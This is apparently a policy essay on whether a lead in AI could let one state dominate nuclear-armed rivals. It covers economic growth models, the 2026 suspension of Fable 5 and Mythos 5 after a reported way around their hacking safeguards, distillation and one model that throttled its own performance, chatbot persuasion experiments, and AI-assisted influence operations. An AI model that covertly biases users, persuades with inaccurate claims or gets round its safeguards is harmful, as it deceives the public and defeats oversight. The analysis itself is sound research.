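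Such growth would not let a state greatly outgrow its rival. If a leader with 60% of the two states' combined output grew at 3.5% a year and its rival at 2.5%, the leader's share would be about 66% after 25 years. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Surprisingly fast progress in AI therefore would not by itself show that the economists were wrong about growth.

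The main theoretical reason for doubt is that the parts of an economy that AI can't improve may hold back the rest. If AI made nine tenths of the work in producing something instant and free, but the last tenth took as long as before and nothing could replace it, output could rise at most tenfold. After that, it would grow only as fast as the last tenth improved. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, describes several models of this kind. In one, by the economists Jones and Tonetti, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but growth stays slow because one task can't easily substitute for another and human labour improves slowly.

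*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such bottlenecks need not be decisive. In its model, better technology in one field of research helps other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't change this as long as automation spread to new tasks fast enough. The dispute is therefore partly about how fast automation will spread, which is an assumption in the models.

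AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to raise American productivity by only 0.71% in total over ten years, because it will mostly automate easy tasks whose results are easy to check. Anton Korinek, who thinks AI will gradually automate harder tasks too, has scenarios with growth of 18% a year. At that rate, a leader's economy would be about 1.4 times the size of a follower's two years behind, a large lead but far short of 99% of the world economy.

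Current economic data support the sceptics so far. In May 2026 AI Frontiers reported census data showing that fewer than 10% of firms in most American sectors were using AI. American labour productivity has been growing at roughly 2.5%, but CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for the business cycle. These figures are weak evidence about the next decade, because they are also consistent with explosive growth in the 2030s. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), describes the usual sequence for a technology with many uses, in which capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and only then does national productivity rise.

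There seems to be a real possibility that the leader in AI will outgrow another state economically, but this depends on several uncertain developments favoring the leader. Outgrowing the other state would not give the leader dominance unless it could also change that state's decisions, such as by withholding goods, buying its firms, or turning wealth into military power.

### Forbidding a rival to grow

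A nuclear-armed laggard in the example would struggle to find a clear moment to make its threat. In year 10 the leader has 67% of output, and its 10% growth rate would look impressive but not threatening. By year 18 the danger is clear, but there has been no particular event to respond to. If the laggard then announced a limit, for example that it would not accept a rival with more than 90% of their combined output, the leader would pass it about nine months later without its government taking any action. The laggard would also be richer than ever, and it would be threatening to destroy that wealth because its rival had more.

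Davidson explicitly leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. But if he is right about diffusion, the leader can't outgrow the rest of the world unless its government bans sales. A ban is a specific decision by an identifiable government, so a laggard could threaten the leader over it and demand access to the technology. The threat would have to make the leader act against its wishes, which Schelling thought much harder than deterring it from acting. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and China's nuclear arsenal did not prevent those restrictions. There is no sign that China made a nuclear threat over them, so the case doesn't show that one would fail, but it suggests that China did not think the chips were worth one.

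Taking resources in space might be a clearer red line for a nuclear state to set. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could use that lead to take most of the solar system's resources. This could make its advantage permanent, whereas without those resources its growth would eventually stop at the limits of technology and others would catch up. He is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, since that depends on whether the first to arrive can shut out the rest.

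Everyone can see a rocket launch and tell who launched it, and a government can easily order its rockets to stay on the ground. So a lagging state could sensibly draw a red line at, say, the first large solar power plant built beyond Earth orbit. But it would be risking its cities over resources it had never owned and could not yet reach, and each launch would take only a tiny part of them. It might do better to ask for a share while the leader still had reason to bargain.

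### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Access to a supplier's AI models can end suddenly, as happened in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models remained available.

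The government appears to have acted because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the order unprecedented. The Commerce Department had long told companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet did not count as exporting it, but now it treated access to a model as an export. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and that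 the company announced access would return the next day.

The order applied to citizens of all eight other nuclear-armed states, including Britain and France, which are close American allies. In Britain, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The users who went to court were outside Britain and France. SC Media UK reported that Legion, a legal AI start-up, sued because its developers in Canada had lost access. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described a suspension that hit non-American users in general, but did not name a French hospital or firm among them.

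Most of Britain's large banks, by contrast, had never had access to Mythos. Anthropic released an early version in April to a select group that included the American bank JPMorgan. Banks wanted it to find weaknesses in their own computer systems. In May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that Anthropic was willing to share Mythos but that the matter had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration" (iTnews, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*). Two weeks after the June controls ended, big British lenders still had no date for getting it. According to Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, Anthropic had by then begun to offer Mythos 5 outside the United States, but only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the local arms of American banks.

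The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe responded to the withdrawal by comparing AI to electricity and warning that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Within days, the French government announced 655 million euros of new public investment in French AI and said that its domestic intelligence agency would stop using software from the American company Palantir (AFP's *French spies drop AI giant Palantir over US overreliance fears* (2026)). President Macron looked for a way to get European users access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Nuclear weapons played no part in these responses, and no one would reasonably have expected them to.

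The episode is limited evidence about dominance. The United States made no political demand, the order affected its own citizens too, and it relented in under three weeks. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when the order came, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* noted, so no hospital can have depended on it much. The alarm was mostly about what a similar order might do in a few years. The episode does establish that a government can cut off an AI model worldwide within hours by sending a letter to one company, and that it may do so without warning its allies.

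### Which cut-off a threat could forbid

The June withdrawal met most of the conditions for a nuclear threat, but far too little was at stake to make one believable. On the earlier scale, where a nuclear war is a loss of 1,000 units for the defender, a cut-off that causes it a loss of 1 unit would justify at most a 0.1% risk of war.

A nuclear threat would be more believable if a supplier used a country's dependence to demand a change of government, but a supplier could use gentler methods to avoid provoking one. It could leave the country waiting for access, as the British banks waited, or offer it an older model or slower service and blame a chip shortage. A company could also refuse access on its own initiative. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its new Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although American organisations received it,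 according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A British government that objected would first have had to decide whether to blame Washington or the company.

Cutting off a country's supply of chips harms it more slowly than cutting off its access to models. A model running in a foreign datacentre stops when its owner turns it off, whereas chips that a country has already installed keep working after the seller bans new sales. The harm grows as those chips become outdated, so the buyer has time to adapt but no obvious moment to resist. It also has few alternatives, since the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Nolan. Building datacentres at home does not necessarily help. The French AI and Digital Council warned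 that American companies could still be made to switch off services running on French soil.

A state that uses this kind of power also weakens it. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) compares AI with satellite navigation. The possibility that the United States could deny others GPS led Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. A three-week cut-off with no demands attached may therefore have been a poor use of American leverage, since it gave everyone a reason to look for alternatives before they depended on American AI for anything vital.

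### How good the alternatives are

The damage from a cut-off depends on the next best model the target can get. If that model is six months behind, the target loses only six months of progress. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones. RUSI, the British defence institute, is more sceptical of such estimates and thinks the leading closed models keep an advantage in the hardest kinds of hacking, but it agrees that the gap has narrowed sharply.

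Many of the best open models are Chinese. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can download and run it. Nobody can switch off a copy already on someone else's computers. Alibaba's Qwen models have become the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and Singapore has built its national programme on them. A country that fears American control can therefore fall back on Chinese models, though it will need China to keep publishing new ones.

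Chinese open models are a less secure fallback for American allies than they seem. The University of Surrey notes that the United States has reportedly considered restricting its own use of these models. If it asked its allies to do the same and they agreed, the American government would control their access to both their main supply of AI and their fallback.

Followers have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The French AI and Digital Council thinks DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories almost certainly closed much of the gap this way. It also reports that Fable 5 automatically limited its own performance when users appeared to be training a copy. Withdrawing a model from foreigners therefore deprives them of that model and also makes the next one harder to copy. If leaders routinely kept their best models at home, a six-month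 delay might grow.

For the growth argument, how much a six-month lead matters could depend on how fast the leader's economy grows. By the rule above, a leader whose economy doubled every year would be only about 1.4 times the size of a follower half a year behind. The leader's economy would need to double about every four weeks to produce 99% of their combined output. But a country can be six months behind in models and many years behind in putting them to work, and the second delay determines how fast its economy grows.

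### Buying the productive base

A leader could also gain power by owning the assets that other countries use to produce goods. The process would begin with market capture. Suppose that American AI tells German workers how to run German factories. If a single American company supplied that AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several competed, Davidson expects that the German firms might keep most of the gains, because they would own the scarce factories. He leaves open whether the AI companies could then use their profits to buy the factories too. The companies might also instruct their AI not to help foreign firms copy the methods it had shown them, and the factory owners would then not know how to run their own factories.

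Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year would need two centuries to buy half of it, even if prices never rose. To dominate sooner, it would have to build machines that copy themselves. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion of these machines into $512 trillion, so a company with a nine-month head start would need them to double every month. Davidson first guessed that doubling would take about a year soon after AGI, but later decided that a faster rate was more plausible because the relevant AI would be considerably better by then.

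Dominating one country would be much cheaper. A country with 3% of the world's capital has about $12 trillion, and the same $1 trillion a year would buy half of that in six years. Buying only the few companies that ran its payments, power and communications would cost even less and might be enough. So foreign ownership could plausibly give a leader power over a medium-sized nuclear state such as Britain or France long before it could do so over the world.

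Nuclear threats are least suited to this mechanism. If the buyers are a dozen competing firms and their investors, there may be no foreign government to threaten, and the host government can block the sales itself. That government would have reason to consider a nuclear threat only if the buyers' government punished it for blocking them, for instance by switching off the models that the host country's other companies relied on.

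## Persuasion of foreign publics and leaders

A foreign government could use persuasion to control a rival without making the demands that a supplier has to make. It could target the rival's public, the few people who govern it, or the AI assistants and search tools that both groups use to learn about the world.

### Publics, governing circles and assistants

Persuading a foreign public gives a state the most power where elections are free. A state that could reliably decide another country's elections would choose who governs there, and politicians who knew this would try to please it. Elsewhere, swaying public opinion gives a foreign state less power over policy, although it can fuel unrest.

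A state's leadership may consist of a few dozen people, such as the head of government, senior ministers, generals and their advisers. A rival that could change their minds at will would immediately control the state's policy, without having to win an election. It could also stop the state from using its nuclear weapons, because the same people make that decision.

A company that controls an AI assistant can decide which facts it puts first, which sources it relies on and which questions it answers vaguely. It can do this on every subject, for years, without openly arguing for anything. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, point out that the builders of persuasive AI could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to it, because they could choose which positions it argues for. A government that could direct that choice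 would share the influence.

Many people are already exposed to this kind of influence from abroad. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and the most popular chatbots outside China are American. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys finding that 10 to 15% of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. British and French voters who do the same usually rely on a foreign company's chatbot.

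A chatbot can answer each person's objections as they come up, while ordinary propaganda sends much the same message to everyone and leaves objections unanswered. One government could run millions of chatbot conversations at once. People also bring their questions to an assistant, whereas propagandists have to find an audience.

### What the experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest recent experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a particular view. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the view from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive ordinary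 model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points. In a follow-up a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In fact-checking, 81% of their claims were rated more accurate than not, but the most persuasive settings tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at first. They also estimated that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up.

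Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of that remained a month later. The effect was larger on people who opposed the candidate. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of an average political advertisement. The effects were larger still in Canada and Poland, and exceeded 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People's opinions may shift more on questions they have thought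 about less.

Newer AI models have been more persuasive than professional persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had 6,923 people chat with an AI or a human, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for weeks and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further than they did. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

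These effects had mostly faded when the same researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of British participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The petitions covered eight causes, including nuclear disarmament. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a foreign power with few sympathisers in a country would have few people to mobilise there.

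There is much less evidence from real elections. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about the ballot measures of November 2024. It had no clear effect on how they voted or whether they said they had voted. The chatbot was meant to inform, so a partisan one might have more effect. But researchers paid people to take part in the persuasion experiments, and few voters may choose to spend a quarter of an hour debating housing policy with a chatbot without being paid.

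### From survey points to power

A researcher on the *Nature* experiment told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect". The effect on votes may be even smaller, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 24 out of 100 will probably still vote against that candidate.

Suppose each conversation raises the chance of a vote for the AI's preferred candidate by 3 percentage points, which is a generous assumption. If that candidate trails by 49% to 51%, the AI must talk to a third of all voters to produce a tie. If the conversations take place a month before the election and two thirds of the effect fades by then, the AI must talk to every voter.

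Some elections are much closer. A combined margin of about 78,000 votes in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the 2016 American presidential election, so about 39,000 people changing sides would have reversed the result. At 3 percentage points per conversation, that would take 1.3 million conversations, or about one for every eleven voters in those states. A popular assistant could easily hold that many, though its owner would have to guess which states would be close.

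Foreign powers tried to sway elections long before AI. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them by the United States. He estimated that this help raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points on average. That is enough to change some governments, but, as with secret party funding, it does not amount to dominance unless the winners could not stay in office without the foreign power's help.

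The leader in AI also may not be much more persuasive than anyone else. In the *Science* experiments, using ten times as much computing power to build a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most convincing of several replies. Domestic parties, the target government and other foreign powers could therefore all obtain persuasive models, and their messages would compete. The experiments mostly measured persuasion when nobody was arguing the other side.

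This makes premise 1 fairly weak if the leader has to win arguments in public. The premise is more plausible if the leader's companies own the assistants that people consult, because a rival with equally persuasive AI could not easily add its own arguments to the assistants' answers.

### Influence operations so far

Governments already use AI for covert persuasion, with little documented success. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes users, very likely in Russia, who generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The institute's website ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked, 34 were copied from other people's work. The posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

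Chinese operators have done no better with American audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two campaigns, one blaming data centres for high electricity bills and the other attacking American tariffs. Most of the posts drew little or no visible response. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused when a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

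Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern among operations that used its Claude models. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages but had almost no real audience. AI made the articles easier to produce, but the operations with the widest reach were those that already had a broadcaster. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce pro-Russian material for a local radio station and arranged for the national broadcaster to air some of it.

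OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see people who use their own models for influence campaigns, and may catch the clumsier ones. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such campaigns emphasises Chinese open models run on local computers, which no American company can monitor. A campaign that worked well might also have gone unnoticed.

### Could persuasion become much stronger?

Amodei worries about propaganda from AI that could influence people over months or years, and no experiment has tested influence over such a long period. Repetition could matter a great deal. If each monthly conversation moved someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survived each month, the total shift would level off at about 17 points. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it would level off at almost 50. This assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful, but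 an assistant that people consult every day would have many opportunities to persuade them.

An AI might also be more persuasive to people who have used it for a long time. In the *Science* experiments, giving models personal information about a participant added less than half a point to their persuasive effect on average. But that information was little more than demographic details and the participant's stated views. An assistant that had helped someone through a divorce would have far more information about them, and they might have come to trust it.

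Leaders might face a persuader with superhuman skill. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that the United States could use sophisticated propaganda to convince China's elite that a war over Taiwan would be unwinnable. According to the essay, such persuasion would probably work very well on an ordinary person who had no help. The essay tentatively argues that leaders with their own AI advisers would resist it, because they would trust these advisers more than the persuader and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

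Truth may be less of an advantage than this suggests. In the contest with the debaters, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell which persuaders were making things up. An adviser that checks claims would help, provided that the leader listens to it and it is unbiased. China can build its own advisers, but a smaller nuclear state might have to get one from the country whose arguments it wants to check, and that country could use the adviser to persuade it. The smaller state could reduce this risk by consulting models from several rival countries, whose biases are unlikely to match.

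A short warning can make ordinary people harder to persuade. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present evidence selectively. This roughly halved the persuasive effect of a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them cut its effect by 6.8 points more than a label that only identified it as AI. Distrust of a foreign assistant might therefore protect people if they suspect its motives.

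Warning people that a chatbot will try to persuade them doesn't always make them harder to persuade. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot argued people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them beforehand that it would try did not detectably weaken the effect. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes.

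Secrecy may make an AI assistant less persuasive. In an experiment on shopping assistants, described in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a sponsored product about 61% of the time when the assistant could promote it freely, but only 41% when the assistant had to hide what it was doing. A government that wants to bias a foreign assistant without getting caught might face the same trade-off.

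A state can also block foreign AI assistants, and sometimes the supplier restricts access itself. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China or Russia, so the operators in its reports had to disguise their locations. The publics most exposed to American assistants therefore live mainly in friendly countries. This limits what the United States could achieve by persuasion against its main nuclear rivals, unless it found another way to reach their people.

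### The 2016 interference

The best-known foreign persuasion campaign against a nuclear-armed state is Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election. Russian military intelligence stole Democratic Party emails and arranged their release. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, ran social media accounts under false American identities, and Facebook estimated that the agency's posts may have reached 126 million people. In January 2017, American intelligence agencies concluded that President Putin had ordered the campaign and preferred Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton.

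The American response was mild and came mostly after the vote. President Obama privately warned Putin in September 2016, and his administration publicly blamed Russia in October. In late December it expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies. In 2018 prosecutors charged the Internet Research Agency and 12 military intelligence officers, and the American military reportedly cut off the agency's internet access on the day of the midterm elections. Russia ran further campaigns despite these measures.

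Nobody seriously proposed a nuclear threat in response to Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 US election, because Russia could have destroyed the United States in return and no missile could have undone the vote. The campaign had killed nobody, and nobody could show that it had changed the result. From 20 January 2017, the candidate Russia had preferred also had the authority to order a launch. If a foreign campaign does decide an election, the winner will decide whether to retaliate for it.

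Russia did not gain control of American policy either. In 2017 the Senate voted 98 to 2 for new sanctions on Russia. Over the following year the Trump administration approved the sale of anti-tank missiles to Ukraine and expelled 60 Russian officials.

### Attribution, threshold and proportion

A nuclear threat against an AI campaign would have to meet the same conditions as any other nuclear threat. Suppose France discovers that its most popular assistant, a foreign one, has for two years given slightly warmer answers about one presidential candidate than about the others. Investigators could measure the bias by asking the assistant the same questions thousands of times, but they would still have to work out who was responsible. The bias might result from a foreign government's order, a decision by the company or an accident of training. Vargiu and Nai report that models arguing for right-leaning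 candidates made more inaccurate claims even though they were instructed to stay factual, so a political imbalance need not be deliberate.

Fake accounts are no easier to attribute. OpenAI concluded that one of the Chinese campaigns probably came from a private company working for provincial governments, so it is unclear what the leadership in Beijing knew. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid the French agency behind the fake news sites, and found no evidence that any government had directed it. The sites targeted France and other countries, so a French threat to retaliate against the source would have been a threat against a business in France.

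The threshold is just as hard to set. No single answer from the assistant would do noticeable harm, and the French government could not say which of several million answers had crossed the threshold. It could set a clearer rule, such as requiring the company to disclose the instructions it gives its model, but it would be very unlikely to go to war over a breach.

Nuclear retaliation would also be out of proportion to most of the harm. On the earlier scale, nuclear war is a loss of 1,000 units for a state, and losing its autonomy is a loss of 100. If a campaign made the loss of autonomy 5 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be 5 units, which would justify at most a 0.5% risk of war. A campaign that only helped one ordinary party beat another would justify far less. The French government could also switch the assistant off, with little harm beyond annoying its users.

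Persuading a leader might give a rival control of the state, which could be harmful enough to make nuclear retaliation proportionate. But the leader would not see the persuasion as an attack, and a threat of retaliation means little if the rival has already won over the person who would carry it out. Other senior officials might notice, but they would probably try to replace the leader or the adviser responsible long before they considered using nuclear weapons.

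## Loss of a regime's control at home

Officials who remove a leader won over by a foreign power may save their state, but they end that leader's rule. A state is a country with its territory, people and legal identity, and it can survive many changes of government. A regime is the group that governs the state and the rules by which that group holds power. In October 1999, seventeen months after Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, its army overthrew Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif. Pakistan kept its territory and its weapons, and Sharif went to prison.

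An arsenal can protect both a state and its regime from invasion, because an invader who takes the capital usually removes the government too. The arsenal does much less for a regime that is losing power at home, since the next government inherits the weapons.

Rulers may also value their regime far more than the officers who would have to launch the missiles do. Suppose, as before, that a nuclear war would be a loss of 1,000 units for everyone. A ruler who expects to die in a revolution might put the regime's fall at 800 and, by the earlier rule, accept up to an 80% risk of nuclear war to prevent it. An officer who expects to serve the next government might put it at 10 and accept only a 1% risk. A nuclear threat to save a regime is therefore hard to believe unless the officers expect to fall with it.

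### Nobody to threaten

A government can't use nuclear weapons on a hostile crowd in its own capital without destroying the city. Police and tanks are more useful, and everyone knows the government might use them. A divided elite is an even worse target, because the ruler's opponents may work alongside the ruler or command the missiles. If the trouble is a stagnating economy, there may be no opponent to threaten. A nuclear threat could help only if a foreign government were causing the trouble and could end it by stopping its interference.

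Proving that a foreign government is behind an uprising is difficult, partly because of how protests grow. Suppose that in a group of ten people, one will protest alone, a second will join once one person is protesting, a third will join once two are, and so on. All ten end up in the street. But if the second person will join only once two others are protesting, the first protests alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published an example like this in 1978, and the economist Timur Kuran later used the same idea to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. People under a dictatorship hide their opinions, so nobody knows how close a crowd is to forming. A foreign intelligence service that emboldened one person might start a revolution or achieve nothing. If a revolution did follow, investigators would find that nearly everyone in the crowd had come because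 others were already protesting.

Even proof of foreign help might not settle who was to blame. If the help raised a government's chance of falling from 20% to 25%, four out of five governments that fell would have fallen without it.

### The Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union is the main test of whether a nuclear arsenal can save a regime, or even a state, from losing control at home. Its arsenal peaked in 1986 at over 40,700 warheads (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). In 1989 it lost its allies in Eastern Europe, and in December 1991 it ceased to exist, although nobody had attacked it. In *Who Saw the Collapse of the USSR Coming?* (Ferreira Marques, 2021), the historian Sergey Radchenko says so few people predicted the collapse because the country outwardly looked like a mighty military power with an extensive security apparatus.

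The Soviet economy was much weaker than the Soviet arsenal. *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) reports a CIA estimate that Soviet output peaked at 57% of American output in 1970, and many economists think even that figure was far too high. By the early 1980s the military took about 40% of the government's budget and 15% to 20% of national output, at least four times the American share. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers and the United States made almost 8.7 million.

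Brooks and Wohlforth argue that this relative decline was the main reason the Soviet Union gave up its old foreign policy. Growth had been slowing since 1960 and fell sharply in the mid-1970s. Supporting Eastern Europe became more expensive, and Soviet officers feared that they could not match the next generation of American weapons, which would depend on microelectronics. Western firms were also spreading production across borders, which put the isolated Soviet economy at a further disadvantage. In October 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told his colleagues that the country could not manage another round of the arms race and would lose it.

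In the decade before Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew only about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. At that rate, the Soviet economy would shrink by about a tenth relative to the American one over a decade. Britain fell behind Germany at a similar pace before 1914, and it cut back its commitments abroad without a change of regime. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that decline put more pressure on the Soviet Union than on Britain, because the Soviet Union was challenging a single, larger rival while carrying a huge military burden. That explains why Soviet leaders felt they had to retreat abroad, but not why their state collapsed.

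Scholars also dispute whether decline determined the policy. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English criticises Brooks and Wohlforth for favouring material causes over others, especially the influence of reformers known as the "new thinkers". The same shortage of money might have led a different leader to cut living standards or tighten control.

In *Pushing and pulling* (2011), the political scientists Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry offer another explanation, that nuclear weapons freed the Soviet Union from fear of territorial aggression while making its own expansion too dangerous. A government that does not expect an invasion can risk giving up buffer states and experimenting at home. Brooks and Wohlforth partly agree. They say in a footnote that nuclear weapons provided a "margin of safety" that made retreat easier for many to accept, but they also point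 out that little about the weapons changed in these years. The arsenal may therefore have made Gorbachev's choices possible, but it can't explain why his predecessors, who had it too, chose differently.

If this account is right, the arsenal deterred foreign armies as intended, and so made it easier for the regime to start reforms that it did not survive. A contributor to Rorotoko's *The Cold War* (2026) rejects a different claim, that Western nuclear deterrence won the Cold War, because Eastern bloc archives show that the Soviet Union never intended to attack Western Europe.

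Gorbachev's reforms went badly. In *The end of the Cold War after 20 years*, a survey of the debate, Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) summarise the economist Anders Åslund's view that his ill-conceived measures turned chronic underperformance into a crisis. They also report the political scientist Jack Snyder's argument that the groups Gorbachev tried to mobilise for reform were too weak to overcome the entrenched system. Much of the elite, meanwhile, was looking for a way to leave power. A review of Vladislav Zubok's book *Collapse* in *American Affairs* quotes a Russian columnist who wrote in 1990 that officials wanted the democrats to let them "retreat safely and with full pockets".

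Nationalism did most to break up the state. Beissinger writes in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* that between 1988 and 1991 a nuclear superpower "exploded, largely under the pressure of its ethnic problems". In a later article, Beissinger describes the national movements as a single tide, in which action in one place strongly affected action elsewhere. The Soviet constitution had divided the country into fifteen national republics with their own governments, so local leaders who wanted independence already had a state to lead. Russia, the largest republic, decided the outcome. In October 1991 its president, Boris Yeltsin, announced his own economic programme and deep cuts to the central ministries. On 8 December he and the leaders of Ukraine and Belarus agreed to dissolve the union.

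Twenty years later, Deudney and Ikenberry found no consensus on the causes, partly because scholars disagreed about which events needed explaining. Economic decline seems to explain the retreat from the Cold War well. Domestic causes better explain the end of the Soviet state, and no nuclear threat could have addressed them.

### What outsiders contributed

The United States and its allies had tried for decades to weaken communist rule from outside. Radio Free Europe broadcast to Eastern Europe and Radio Liberty to the Soviet Union, and the CIA secretly funded both until the early 1970s. A. Ross Johnson and Eugene Parta, both former senior officials at the stations, estimated that up to a third of Soviet urban adults and almost half of Eastern European adults listened to Western broadcasts. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, these listeners could hear about the fallout while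 their own media reported very little.

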